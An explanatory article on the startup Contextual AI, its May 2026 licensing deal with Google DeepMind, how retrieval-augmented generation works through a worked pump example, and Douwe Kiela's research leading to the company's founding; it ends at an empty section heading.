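# Contextual AI and the technology Google DeepMind licensed in May 2026

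## What Contextual AI sold and how retrieval-augmented generation works

Contextual AI is a startup in Mountain View, California, that built AI systems to answer questions using a company's own documents. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, the AI research laboratory of Google's parent Alphabet, agreed to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of the startup's researchers, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) put the price at roughly $100 million, while *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (Babu and Cai, 2026) put it at $80 million to $90 million. Both relied on unnamed sources.

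Contextual AI's main product was a platform for building agents, which its *Glossary* defines as applications that search a customer's connected files and write cited answers from what they find. The company pitched the platform for recurring expert work, such as answering support questions from product manuals or tracing a device failure through test logs. It lists Qualcomm, Advantest, Nvidia and HSBC among its customers. Developers who already had their own system could buy individual parts instead, most of which address a specific type of failure in such systems.

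### Why a language model alone falls short

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one small piece at a time. Without outside help, it can draw only on what is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted.

Such a model can't reliably answer a company's questions about its own affairs, because its training data did not include the company's manuals, contracts or test logs, which sit on private servers. The training data also goes out of date. Wolfberg, in *From RAG to Richness*, an article for the chipmaker and Contextual AI investor Nvidia, recounts that Kiela's team at Facebook recognized soon after 2018 that a model's knowledge was limited to its training data. Even a very capable model would therefore be of little use to many businesses without a way to reach fresh information. Web search, which many AI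 assistants now include, helps with outdated public facts but not with documents behind a company's login.

Worse, the model usually answers anyway. Because it generates plausible text, it can give a plausible torque figure for a pump whether or not its training data included the pump's manual. A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources. Readers often cannot tell a hallucination from a correct statement by its tone.

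A company could retrain the model on its files, but it would have to repeat this whenever a manual was revised, and the retrained model could not reliably cite the page an answer came from. Pasting the files into the question works well for a few documents, but not for the collections of millions of pages that Contextual AI advertised its platform for.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids both problems. The system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives only those to a language model, which writes its answer from them. Kiela's team published the method, and a formula for it, in 2020.

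### One question through the system

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A pump maker has a manual for its P-40 pump and a later service bulletin. A technician asks, "What torque do the housing bolts on a P-40 pump need with a steel gasket?"

Before any question arrives, the system has to prepare the documents. A parser turns each PDF into text and tables, and another program splits the result into chunks, passages short enough to search and pass on separately. Contextual AI offered four ways of splitting. The default follows a document's sections and subsections, which suits technical manuals. Customers could also split by headings alone or page by page (useful for slides). The fourth option cuts at a fixed length, and the company included it mostly as a baseline and did not recommend it for most uses. Splitting the pump documents by section gives these four chunks,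 among many others (Nm stands for newton metres, the unit of torque):

- Manual, section 4.2: "P-40 housing bolts: tighten to 45 Nm in a cross pattern."
- Manual, section 6.1: "P-40 mounting bolts: tighten to 80 Nm."
- Service bulletin, 2024: "P-40 with metal seal: tighten casing screws to 60 Nm, not 45."
- Manual, section 9.3: "Store steel gaskets flat and dry."

The correct answer, 60 Nm, is in the bulletin, which uses the terms "metal seal" for the steel gasket and "casing screws" for the housing bolts.

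Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more; two will do here. When the technician's question comes in, the system converts it in the same way, say into (0.6, 0.8). The retriever, the part of a RAG system that finds candidate passages, then compares the question with the chunks. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of the question's embedding q and the chunk's embedding d:

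similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as arrows in space, which is 1 here because every embedding in this example has length 1. Section 4.2 has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

Search by meaning can fail to distinguish similar part numbers or names, so many retrievers also score chunks on the words they share with the question. Contextual AI set the default weights at 0.9 for similarity and 0.1 for keywords, and suggested raising the keyword weight where exact terminology matters. With the default weights, the four chunks score as follows.

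| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity | Keyword score | Combined score | Reranker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2, housing bolts, 45 Nm | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Section 6.1, mounting bolts, 80 Nm | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Bulletin, metal seal, 60 Nm | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Section 9.3, gasket storage | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

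The bulletin ranks third by combined score, behind a passage about the wrong bolts. The last column is for the reranker, a model that reorders the retriever's candidates so that the most useful ones reach the generator. The retriever compresses each chunk into an embedding before any question is asked. A cross-encoder, a common type of reranker, instead processes the question and a chunk together, so it can match "metal seal" with "steel gasket" in context. This takes more computation per chunk, so the system runs the reranker only on the candidates, of which Contextual AI allowed up to 100 by default. Its reranker also accepted instructions in plain language, such as a preference for recent documents. Contextual AI said the reranker put relevance to the question ahead of these instructions.

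Suppose the system keeps the top two chunks, the bulletin and section 4.2. It sends them, with the question and some standing instructions, to the generator, the language model that writes the answer from the retrieved passages. The generator writes, "Tighten the housing bolts to 60 Nm. The manual's 45 Nm does not apply with a metal seal." Each sentence has a citation that links to the bulletin, so the technician can check it.

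The system can also check an answer for groundedness, the degree to which the retrieved passages support its claims. Contextual AI offered this check as an option, off by default. The check broke the answer into claims, compared each with the retrieved passages and showed the unsupported ones in yellow. If the generator had added "Replace the bolts at every service", two of the three claims would have had support. A separate setting instructed the generator to leave out commentary and use only facts from the retrieved passages.

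### How an error at each stage reaches the answer

Each stage works from the output of the one before it, without access to the original document. If the bulletin gives its torque values in a table and the parser turns the 60 into an 80, the retriever, reranker and generator can all work correctly and still give the technician 80 Nm with a citation to the bulletin. The answer also passes the groundedness check, because the chunk contains the number 80. Someone would have to open the original page to catch the error.

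Parsing errors of this sort are common. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested agents on documents that include old US Treasury bulletins, and reports a failure rate of 40% to 50% from parsing errors, such as misread numbers and misaligned tables, when baseline agents worked from the original PDFs. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models on 1,475 generated pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a version that had actually been photographed, copied or shared. The best model averaged 79.69 points out of 100, and the mean was 63.84. Scores on the third version averaged 11.61 points lower than on the clean one, so parsing is likely to be less accurate for a firm whose older manuals exist only as scans.

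Overall scores can also hide the errors that do the most damage. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a page on which one parser invented a whole table of percentages. An older scoring method gave that output and a faithful one the same score, 98.6 out of 100. The paper's own method, which penalizes errors by how badly they could mislead a reader, gave the flawed output 58.7 and the faithful one 100. The best parser in the test scored 90.1 overall, against 85.7 for the best general model that takes images as input. Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose own parser came first, so the ranking deserves some caution. Layout also matters. In experiments reported in *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026), damage aimed at a page's structure hurt later retrieval much more than erasing an equal area of the page.

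The harm from a bad split is harder to notice. If the chunk boundary falls after "P-40 with metal seal", the next chunk reads "tighten casing screws to 60 Nm, not 45", and a technician with an ordinary rubber gasket gets a figure meant for a different pump. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe a case from a system they built. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system answered from a vague passage. The retriever had given the right passage a low score because it began with "the country" and never named the Philippines.

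The retriever can also miss a passage that was split well. The bulletin scored 0.56, and in a collection with thousands of chunks about the P-40, a hundred others could easily score higher. The bulletin would then never reach the reranker, and the generator would answer 45 Nm from section 4.2, which is grounded and cited but wrong for this pump. Retrieving more chunks lowers the risk but gives the reranker more to sort.

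A wrong order has the same effect when the system keeps only the top-ranked chunks. Without the reranker, the top two would have been those on the housing bolts (45 Nm) and the mounting bolts (80 Nm). Leung and colleagues asked their system which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. It retrieved the passage with the eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed that passage below the cut-off, and the system named the defendant who had received four years. Contextual AI warned that a strict filter makes the system refuse questions it could have answered.

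Even with the right passages, the generator may misread them or fill a gap with a claim they don't support. Leung and colleagues' system was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. It had passages about 2018, but none mentioned fundraising, and it replied that the company had raised no funds. The correct response was that the documents did not contain the answer. The generator may also draw on its training data instead of the passages. It might have learned a value of 50 Nm from public manuals for similar pumps, and it could write that number and cite the bulletin for it. A groundedness check can help catch this kind of error because no supplied passage contains the number 50.

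How often a model answers from memory instead of the supplied text depends heavily on the test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a passage with a different one, models kept to the remembered answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues supplied a fluent text that contradicted the model's memory, models followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. But following the supplied text can also lead to wrong answers. In a third experiment the paper cites, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was tested on questions that called for its own knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when plausible contradicting text came with them. Relying on the supplied text still seems worthwhile for a company's private documents, since the model's memory is of little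 use there, but a generator that keeps strictly to its sources will also repeat a parser's mistakes.

The sources may also contradict each other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from conflicts between memory and text. In the pump example, the manual gives 45 Nm and the bulletin gives 60 Nm. Contextual AI marketed its reranker as a way to resolve such contradictions.

Leung and colleagues also tried to measure which stage causes the most errors. Their system answered 3,108 English questions about financial, legal and medical documents and got 832 wrong. An automatic classifier assigned 239 of those errors to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. The count excludes parsing errors because their categories leave out faults in the documents themselves. Outright fabrication, the focus of most public discussion of hallucination, was the main fault in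 only 34 cases.

These shares are rough, because the classifier matched human annotators on the responsible stage in only 57.8% of the cases they checked. The humans attributed 161 of 377 errors to retrieval and 93 to generation, while the classifier assigned 127 to retrieval and 122 to generation. Leung and colleagues then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks along, but left the generator unchanged. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. By the classifier's count, generator errors rose from 272 to 288 and made up more than half of the remaining errors.

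## Douwe Kiela's research and the 2020 RAG paper

Kiela joined Facebook AI Research in 2016 and did the research behind Contextual AI's products there. He was born in Amsterdam in 1986, studied cognitive artificial intelligence and philosophy at Utrecht University, and then took a master's degree in logic at the University of Amsterdam. During that degree he spent a semester at New York University with the philosopher David Chalmers. He told Potts and Yu, in *Podcast episode* (2022), that he realized there that pure philosophy was probably not very interesting unless it connected to the real world. He went on to a second master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge.

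His doctoral thesis, submitted in 2016 and published as *Deep embodiment* (Kiela, 2017), is about the grounding problem. Computer models of meaning at the time represented a word by the words that tend to appear near it. Such a model can link "coffee" to "cup" and "drink", but nothing in it corresponds to the taste or smell of coffee. Kiela added images, sounds and smells to the text, and the combined models did better than text-only ones on a variety of tasks. For smell, he described each item by the chemical compounds in it. He recalled in the 2022 interview that these descriptions matched people's judgments of which smells are similar more closely than the text-based representations of the day did.

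Grounding in this sense means connecting words to perception. A RAG answer is grounded in a narrower sense, which concerns only the retrieved passages. In both cases, the words have to match something outside the language model.

### Talk the Walk and the limits of language without perception

At Facebook, Kiela worked on grounded language and on programs that communicate with one another. *Talk the Walk* (de Vries, Shuster and colleagues, 2018), on which Kiela was last author, turned the grounding problem into a navigation game for two players. A "tourist" sees 360-degree photographs of a New York street corner and can turn or walk forward. A "guide" has a map with the destination marked but can't see where the tourist is. The map has no street names, only broad labels such as "bar" or "bank", so the two have to talk to work out where the tourist is standing.

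The team photographed parts of five neighborhoods and paid online workers to play. Pairs succeeded in 76.74% of finished games, and the resulting dataset has more than 10,000 successful dialogues. A successful game took an average of more than 62 messages and moves.

De Vries and colleagues then trained models on the hardest part of the guide's job, inferring the tourist's position from their messages. Each game used 16 corners, so a random guess would be right 6.25% of the time. The best model found the right corner 16.17% of the time when given one message from a human tourist, and only 20.33% of the time with up to five. Human messages were often vague. For example, one tourist standing by a bar wrote "a field of some type".

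When two models developed their own code of numbers instead of using English, accuracy rose to 69.85%. On the full game, a pair using such a code succeeded 88.33% of the time, more often than people. However, the models had an advantage, because the researchers gave them a correct list of the landmarks at each corner after early tests showed that they could barely recognize landmarks in the photographs. The model tourist also wandered at random until the guide predicted that it was at the destination, which took about 34 steps, compared with 15 for people. With the same landmark lists but English messages, the models succeeded 50% of the time.

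### Dynabench and the measurement of progress

By 2020 Kiela had become more interested in how researchers test their models. Language models were beating human scores on standard benchmarks within about a year of their release, yet still failed on simple examples. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) attributes this partly to models exploiting patterns in a fixed test. In one set of questions about pictures, for instance, the answer to "how many" was often "2", so a model could score well without counting.

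Dynabench, a website that Kiela's team opened in September 2020, replaced fixed tests with examples that people write to fool the model. An annotator writes an example and immediately sees the model's answer. For instance, an annotator might try to get a glowing restaurant review labeled negative by adding that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon. If the model is wrong, other people check that the example is fair. Researchers then train a better model on the collected examples and start another round.

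The main measure is the validated model error rate, the number of errors that people confirmed divided by the number of examples collected. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, reported rates for the first four tasks:

| Task | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 36,406 | 33.74% |
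| Positive, negative or neutral tone | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 41,255 | 43.90% |

These rates overstate the error rate in ordinary use because the models were tested by people looking for weaknesses. They also can't be compared across tasks, because the models and instructions differed. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that examples written to fool a model can be unnatural. They also noted an earlier study in which training a question-answering model only on such examples made it worse on ordinary ones. Training on both kinds together avoided this. The method was also expensive, at close to $1.00 per example in an earlier project of the same type, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two conventional datasets. Kiela and colleagues hoped the examples would stay useful for longer, which would justify the price.

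A later experiment supported part of the idea. Kiela told Potts and Yu that adversarial examples made better training data than ordinary ones, and that the gain was larger when the researchers replaced the target model after every round. Kiela was again last author on the follow-up, *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers submitted the models themselves so that the platform could also measure speed, memory use and robustness.

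Kiela's interest in testing was partly practical. He said in 2022 that banks had judged tone using models trained on film or restaurant reviews rather than financial language, and that proper adversarial testing would probably have revealed the mismatch. Amanpreet Singh, who later founded Contextual AI with Kiela, also co-wrote the Dynabench paper.

### The 2020 paper and its authors

Lewis, Perez and colleagues published the RAG paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, in May 2020, a few months before Dynabench opened. (NLP stands for natural language processing.) They set out to give a language model a store of text that people could inspect and replace. They called the model's parameters its parametric memory and the searchable text its non-parametric memory.

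The paper has twelve authors. Patrick Lewis, then at Facebook and University College London, is first. Ethan Perez of New York University is second, and Kiela said in the 2022 interview that Perez was his PhD student. Kiela is last, a position that in this field often goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work, though the paper does not describe each author's contribution. Later descriptions usually present Kiela as the team's leader. Wolfberg credits the paper to "Kiela and his team", and the speaker biography in SXSW London's *Douwe Kiela* says he "pioneered" the method. Kiela told Potts and Yu only that he "was involved in" it. Wolfberg also implies that Singh co-wrote the paper, but Singh is not listed as an author.

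Google's REALM, from earlier in 2020, had already combined search with a language model by training a retriever and the model together. REALM and similar systems answered questions by copying a span of words from a passage. Lewis and colleagues used a model that could write any text, so the same design could also answer in full sentences, write quiz clues and check claims.

Their system had three parts:

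- **The retriever** was the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), which other Facebook researchers and Lewis had published a month earlier. It has two copies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. One copy converts passages into embeddings and the other converts questions. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that it beat BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, by 9 to 19 percentage points on how often the top 20 passages contained the answer.
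- **The index** held English Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words, with an embedding for each. It took up about 100 gigabytes of memory, which the team later compressed to 36.
- **The generator** was BART-large, a Facebook model with 406 million parameters that had learned to restore damaged text. The system put each retrieved passage together with the question and passed both to BART.

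### The formula

Write x for the question, z for a passage and y for an answer. The retriever scores each passage by the product of its embedding d(z) and the question's embedding q(x), which is the top of the cosine similarity fraction. It then turns the scores of the top k passages into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(z|x) = exp(d(z) · q(x)) / (sum of the same expression over the top k passages)

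The generator in turn gives a probability p(y|x,z) that y is the answer, given the question and one particular passage. Nobody tells the system which passage is the right one to use, so it considers each of them and weights the results by the retrieval probabilities:

p(y|x) = sum over z of p(z|x) × p(y|x,z)

Strictly, this is an approximation, because it leaves out all passages below the top k. In training, k was 5 or 10.

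The pump from the previous section can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. The right answer to the technician's question is 60 Nm, from the service bulletin. The retriever returns the manual's section 4.2 (45 Nm) with probability 0.6 and the bulletin with probability 0.4. Given section 4.2, the generator assigns the right answer a probability of 0.2. Given the bulletin, it assigns 0.9. The total is

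0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48

The bulletin contributes 0.36 of the right answer's 0.48 probability, or 75%, although the retriever gave it a probability of only 40%. Training makes the right answer more probable, partly by changing the passages' scores. The push on each score is the passage's share of the total minus its retrieval probability, which is 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35 for the bulletin and 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35 for section 4.2. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the bulletin's retrieval probability would rise from 0.40 to about 0.57, and the probability of the right answer from 0.48 to about 0.60.

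The training data therefore needs only questions and correct answers. Nobody has to label the bulletin as the passage to find, which matters because such labels are expensive and often don't exist. The same shares also determine how much each passage counts in the generator's update. In this example, 75% of the weight falls on the case where the generator's input includes the bulletin.

### What the team trained and what it froze

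Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the half of the retriever that converts questions into embeddings. They froze the half that converts passages, along with the index. Training the passage half would have made the index outdated, so they would have had to recompute its 21 million embeddings at intervals during training. REALM recomputed its index this way, but Lewis and colleagues got strong results without doing so.

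Since the passage embeddings are fixed, training can change the scores only by changing how the system converts questions into embeddings. In the pump example, training moves the question's embedding toward the bulletin's and away from section 4.2's. The paper lists 626 million trainable parameters, but 110 million of these belong to the frozen half of the retriever, so training changed about 516 million.

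The retriever had also been trained earlier, for DPR, on questions with marked passages from two of the datasets on which Lewis and colleagues later tested it. Their own training did not require marked passages, but the system as a whole had benefited from them.

### RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token

The paper has two versions of the formula, which differ in when the system averages over the passages. A model like BART writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. RAG-Sequence computes that product separately for each passage and then takes the weighted sum:

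p(y|x) = sum over z of [p(z|x) × product over i of p(yᵢ|x, z, earlier tokens)]

RAG-Token takes the weighted sum anew for every token and then multiplies:

p(y|x) = product over i of [sum over z of p(z|x) × p(yᵢ|x, z, earlier tokens)]

RAG-Sequence assumes that one passage accounts for the whole answer, while RAG-Token can draw each word from a different passage. The two are the same when the answer is a single token.

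The difference matters in one of the paper's examples, where the system had to write a clue in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* for the answer "Hemingway". One retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each passage has a retrieval probability of 0.5, each title counts as one token, and a title has a probability of 0.9 given the passage that mentions it and 0.1 given the other. RAG-Sequence then gives a clue that names both books a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. RAG-Token gives each title a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the probability for both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

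In the real experiment, RAG-Token relied heavily on the matching passage for the start of each title, but after that the choice of passage made little difference. When the researchers gave plain BART the words "The Sun", it completed the title without any passage. The retrieved text had prompted BART to produce something already stored in its parameters, so even RAG-Token did not write only from its sources.

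RAG-Token did better on the quiz clues, which often combine two facts, while RAG-Sequence did better on most of the short questions. RAG-Sequence takes more computation because it searches for good answers separately for each passage, then scores each answer against the passages that did not produce it.

### Results against the systems of 2020

The main test was open-domain question answering, in which a system gets a factual question without being told where to find the answer. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. TriviaQA has scores for two test sets because earlier papers had used different ones.

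| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA, standard test | TriviaQA, Wikipedia test | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, no retrieval | 34.5 | – | 50.1 | 37.4 | – |
| T5-11B with extra pretraining, no retrieval | 36.6 | – | 60.5 | 44.7 | – |
| REALM | 40.4 | – | – | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| DPR with an answer extractor | 41.5 | 57.9 | – | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 55.2 | 66.1 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
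| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 56.8 | 68.0 | 45.2 | 52.2 |

These systems are long out of date, and their scores are useful only for comparing the designs at the time. RAG had the best result on three of the four datasets and lost narrowly to DPR on the standard TriviaQA test. The comparison with T5, a Google model that answered from its parameters alone, was probably more important for what followed. T5-11B had 11 billion parameters, more than 17 times as many as RAG, but scored 10 points lower on Natural Questions. A T5 model closer to RAG's size scored 28.9. Looking facts up improved accuracy more than storing them in a larger model did, and it required far fewer parameters.

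DPR's full question-answering system also used a reranker, and RAG beat that system on most of the datasets without using one. Contextual AI later made a reranker one of its main products, for use on document collections very different from Wikipedia.

Lewis and colleagues also measured how much training the retriever contributed. On the Natural Questions development set, RAG-Sequence scored 31.8 with keyword search, 41.2 with the DPR retriever frozen, and 44.0 with the retriever trained. The corresponding scores for RAG-Token were 29.7, 37.8 and 43.5. Most of the improvement came from replacing keyword search with DPR. Training the retriever together with the generator added 2.8 points for RAG-Sequence and 5.7 for RAG-Token. Those gains are modest, but they are early evidence for the joint training that Contextual AI later sold as RAG 2.0. Keyword search scored higher on one task, checking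 claims against Wikipedia. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this is because such claims are full of names, which a search for exact words finds well.

To test longer text, the team asked people to compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, each with one clue from RAG-Token and one from BART alone. The judges found RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. In most of the remaining pairs, they rated both clues good, rated both poor, or disagreed.

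When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer to a Natural Questions item, RAG still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. A system that copies its answers from the passages would have scored zero on those items. Some of RAG's correct answers may have come from clues in the passages, but others probably came from BART's memory, and a user could not check those against a source. These answers count as correct on the benchmark, but a bank or manufacturer that wants answers only from its own files would often consider them unsupported.

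The joint training could also fail. In early experiments on tasks such as story writing, the retriever "collapsed" and returned the same passages whatever the input. The generator then learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues suggested that this may happen because such tasks depend less on facts, or because longer outputs give the retriever a weaker signal about which passages helped.

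### Swapping the index

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether the system's knowledge could be updated without more training. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then built a second index from the 2016 edition of Wikipedia and asked the same trained model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

| Index | Correct for the 2016 leaders | Correct for the 2018 leaders |
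|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The answers depended on the index, so a team could change them by replacing the documents. The test was small and used one type of question, and about three in ten answers were wrong even with the matching index. But it covered the case that matters most to a business whose manuals and prices change.

The 2020 paper used the name RAG for a specific design in which the retriever and generator are trained together. The term is now much broader. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses it for any retrieval that supports a generator, and *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) cites work on "corrective", "adaptive" and "agentic" variants. Many systems now called RAG use little of the 2020 formula.

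### Retrieval and hallucination in conversation

The 2020 paper reported that RAG hallucinated less than BART but measured this only indirectly. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), on which Kiela was the fourth of five authors, tested the effect in dialogue. Dialogue is harder than answering single questions because the system has to work out what to search for from a whole conversation. The researchers used conversations in which one person had looked things up in Wikipedia, and tested the models on topics that had not come up in training.

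Along with the two RAG versions, Shuster and colleagues tested Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which processes each passage separately and then lets the generator draw on all of them at once. FiD has no way to train its retriever, so they paired it with one already trained with RAG and called the combination FiD-RAG. All the systems in the comparison below used BART as the generator. Judges marked whether each response contained some correct knowledge, whether any of it was false, and whether it made them want to continue the conversation.

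| System | Passages | Some correct knowledge | Hallucination | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 34.1% | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 94.9% | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% | 81.4% |

The judges were researchers from the same laboratory and rated only 100 responses, so the gap between 7.9% and 9.6% means little. The fall from 68.2% to below 10% is too large to be explained by the small sample. However, the judges found the RAG-Sequence responses less engaging than BART's.

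FiD-RAG's hallucination rate more than doubled with 25 passages instead of 5, even though RAG-Token's scores on some standard automatic measures improved with the larger number. RAG-Token, which can combine passages within a sentence, also hallucinated more than RAG-Sequence. Shuster and colleagues concluded that adding many documents can harm the output in ways that the usual scores don't reflect. Following the advice to retrieve more chunks when a system misses the right one can therefore increase hallucination.

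One exchange in the study was about the French footballer Thierry Henry. BART on its own generated the claim that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. FiD-RAG gave the correct year, 1977, but described him as the current manager of Monaco. The researchers' copy of Wikipedia supported that description, but he had left the job since the copy was made, so only a newer index would fix the error.

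### From Facebook to Hugging Face

Kiela left Meta, formerly Facebook, after about five years. In January 2022 he became head of research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares open AI models. Around the same time, he became an adjunct professor in Stanford's Symbolic Systems program. Retrieval was one of five large projects at Hugging Face that spring.

In the interview with Chris Potts and Yu that April, Potts asked whether the best system for answering questions from the web would be one giant language model or one with a separate search component. Kiela chose search, and admitted to some bias. His main reason was that an operator can decide which documents to trust and index only those, whereas nobody can choose what a model memorizes from the internet. He also described how a large company might organize such a system, with one large, high-quality index holding most of the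 knowledge and many small "reader" models drawing on it, each trained by a different team for its own needs. Staff could add documents at any time and retrain the whole index perhaps once a week or once a month. Kiela presented this as a direction for the field, about a year before he and Singh founded Contextual AI.

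## Founding, investors and first customers, 2023 to August 2024

Douwe Kiela and Amanpreet Singh founded Contextual AI in early 2023, after working together at Facebook and then at Hugging Face. Kiela became chief executive and Singh chief technology officer.

Accounts differ on how Kiela and Singh met. The founders wrote in Contextual AI's *Announcing our $20m seed round* (2023) that they started working together at Facebook in 2016, the year Kiela joined. According to Bain Capital Ventures' *Bringing Context to Enterprise AI*, they met while working on hateful memes, which they published on in 2020. Singh spent part of the time between 2016 and 2020 at New York University, the affiliation he gave on *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a widely used set of language tests that rewarded models for sharing knowledge across tasks.

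### Singh's research on text and images

Much of Singh's work at Facebook was on models that handle text and images together. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) was about visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about photographs. An earlier study had found that up to 21% of visually impaired people's questions about their surroundings required reading text in the picture, such as the temperature setting on an oven. The leading models failed at this. Singh and colleagues collected 45,336 such questions and added an existing text-recognition program to a question-answering model. The new model could answer from a fixed list of words or copy a word from the photograph.

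Singh and colleagues thought it "hopelessly implausible" that one network would learn all the necessary skills just from practice on questions and answers, and recommended building in specialized components. Contextual AI later took a similar view of business software. It went further by seeking to train the parts of its system together, whereas Singh and colleagues had left the text-recognition program unchanged.

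The hateful memes project tested whether models could combine a picture with its caption. "Love the way you smell today" is harmless, and so is a photograph of a skunk, but together they are an insult. For *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), including Singh, built a set of 10,000 memes. Where possible, they paired each hateful meme with a harmless version made by changing its picture or caption, so a model that used only the text or only the image would get many of them wrong. Half of the test memes were hateful. Trained people classified 84.7% correctly, compared with 69.5% for the best model and 62.8% for a model that used only the text.

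The founders' last large project at Facebook was *FLAVA* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2021), on which Kiela was last author. The team trained a single model for images, text and the two combined, and tested it on 35 tasks. It learned from 70 million public pairs of images and text, while CLIP, a comparable model from OpenAI, used 400 million private pairs. The team called a "universal" model of this sort a promising direction for the field, but about eighteen months after the paper, Singh and Kiela were telling businesses that they did not need one.

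### The seed round and the pitch at launch

The venture capital firm Bain Capital Ventures met the founders early in 2023 and agreed within days to lead their seed round, a startup's first substantial funding. The firm had already seen their research on the desks of technology chiefs who were building on language models. The round came to $20 million. Vu dated it to April 2023 in *Leading Contextual AI's Series A* (2024), and the founders announced it on June 7. Lightspeed, Greycroft and SV Angel also invested, as did individuals including Elad Gil, Lip-Bu Tan and Sarah Guo. Bain Capital Ventures listed several AI researchers as individual investors too, including Chris Potts, who had interviewed Kiela about retrieval the year before.

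The company first worked from Bain Capital Ventures' new AI incubator in Palo Alto. Bain Capital Ventures and VentureBeat both put the staff at a dozen, while SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI launches with $20M to build more reliable large language models* (2023) reported eight employees and plans to hire 12 more by the end of the year. Part of the money was for computing infrastructure to train language models, and Bain Capital Ventures praised the founders for getting scarce AI chips on good terms.

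The founders' pitch was that existing language models were impressive but "not suitable for work". They listed six problems: data privacy, customizability, hallucination, compliance, staleness, and latency and cost. By compliance they meant that a company has no clear-cut way to remove or correct information inside a trained model. To address these problems, they proposed a form of RAG more tightly integrated than the systems developers were then assembling from a database and someone else's model.

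Retrieval helps with only some of these problems. A company can update the answers by changing the documents, as the 2020 experiment with political leaders showed, and can adapt the system to a new use the same way. Deleting a document removes it from future searches, but the model may have learned the same facts in training. Privacy depends more on where the software runs. Contextual AI planned to let customers run its models on their own cloud infrastructure, so their data would not have to leave their own networks.

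The founders relied on smaller models for speed and cost. They said companies needed "artificial specialized intelligence", a play on ASI, which usually stands for artificial superintelligence. In their view, a business that wanted help with a specific problem had no reason to pay for a model that could answer questions about Shakespeare and quantum physics.

They also wrote that it was "very dangerous" to leave this technology to a few big companies, and promised to use and contribute to open-source software. Three years later, Kiela agreed to join Google DeepMind. At launch, Contextual AI named no customers but said several Fortune 500 companies were discussing pilots.

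### "Systems over models" and "specialization over AGI"

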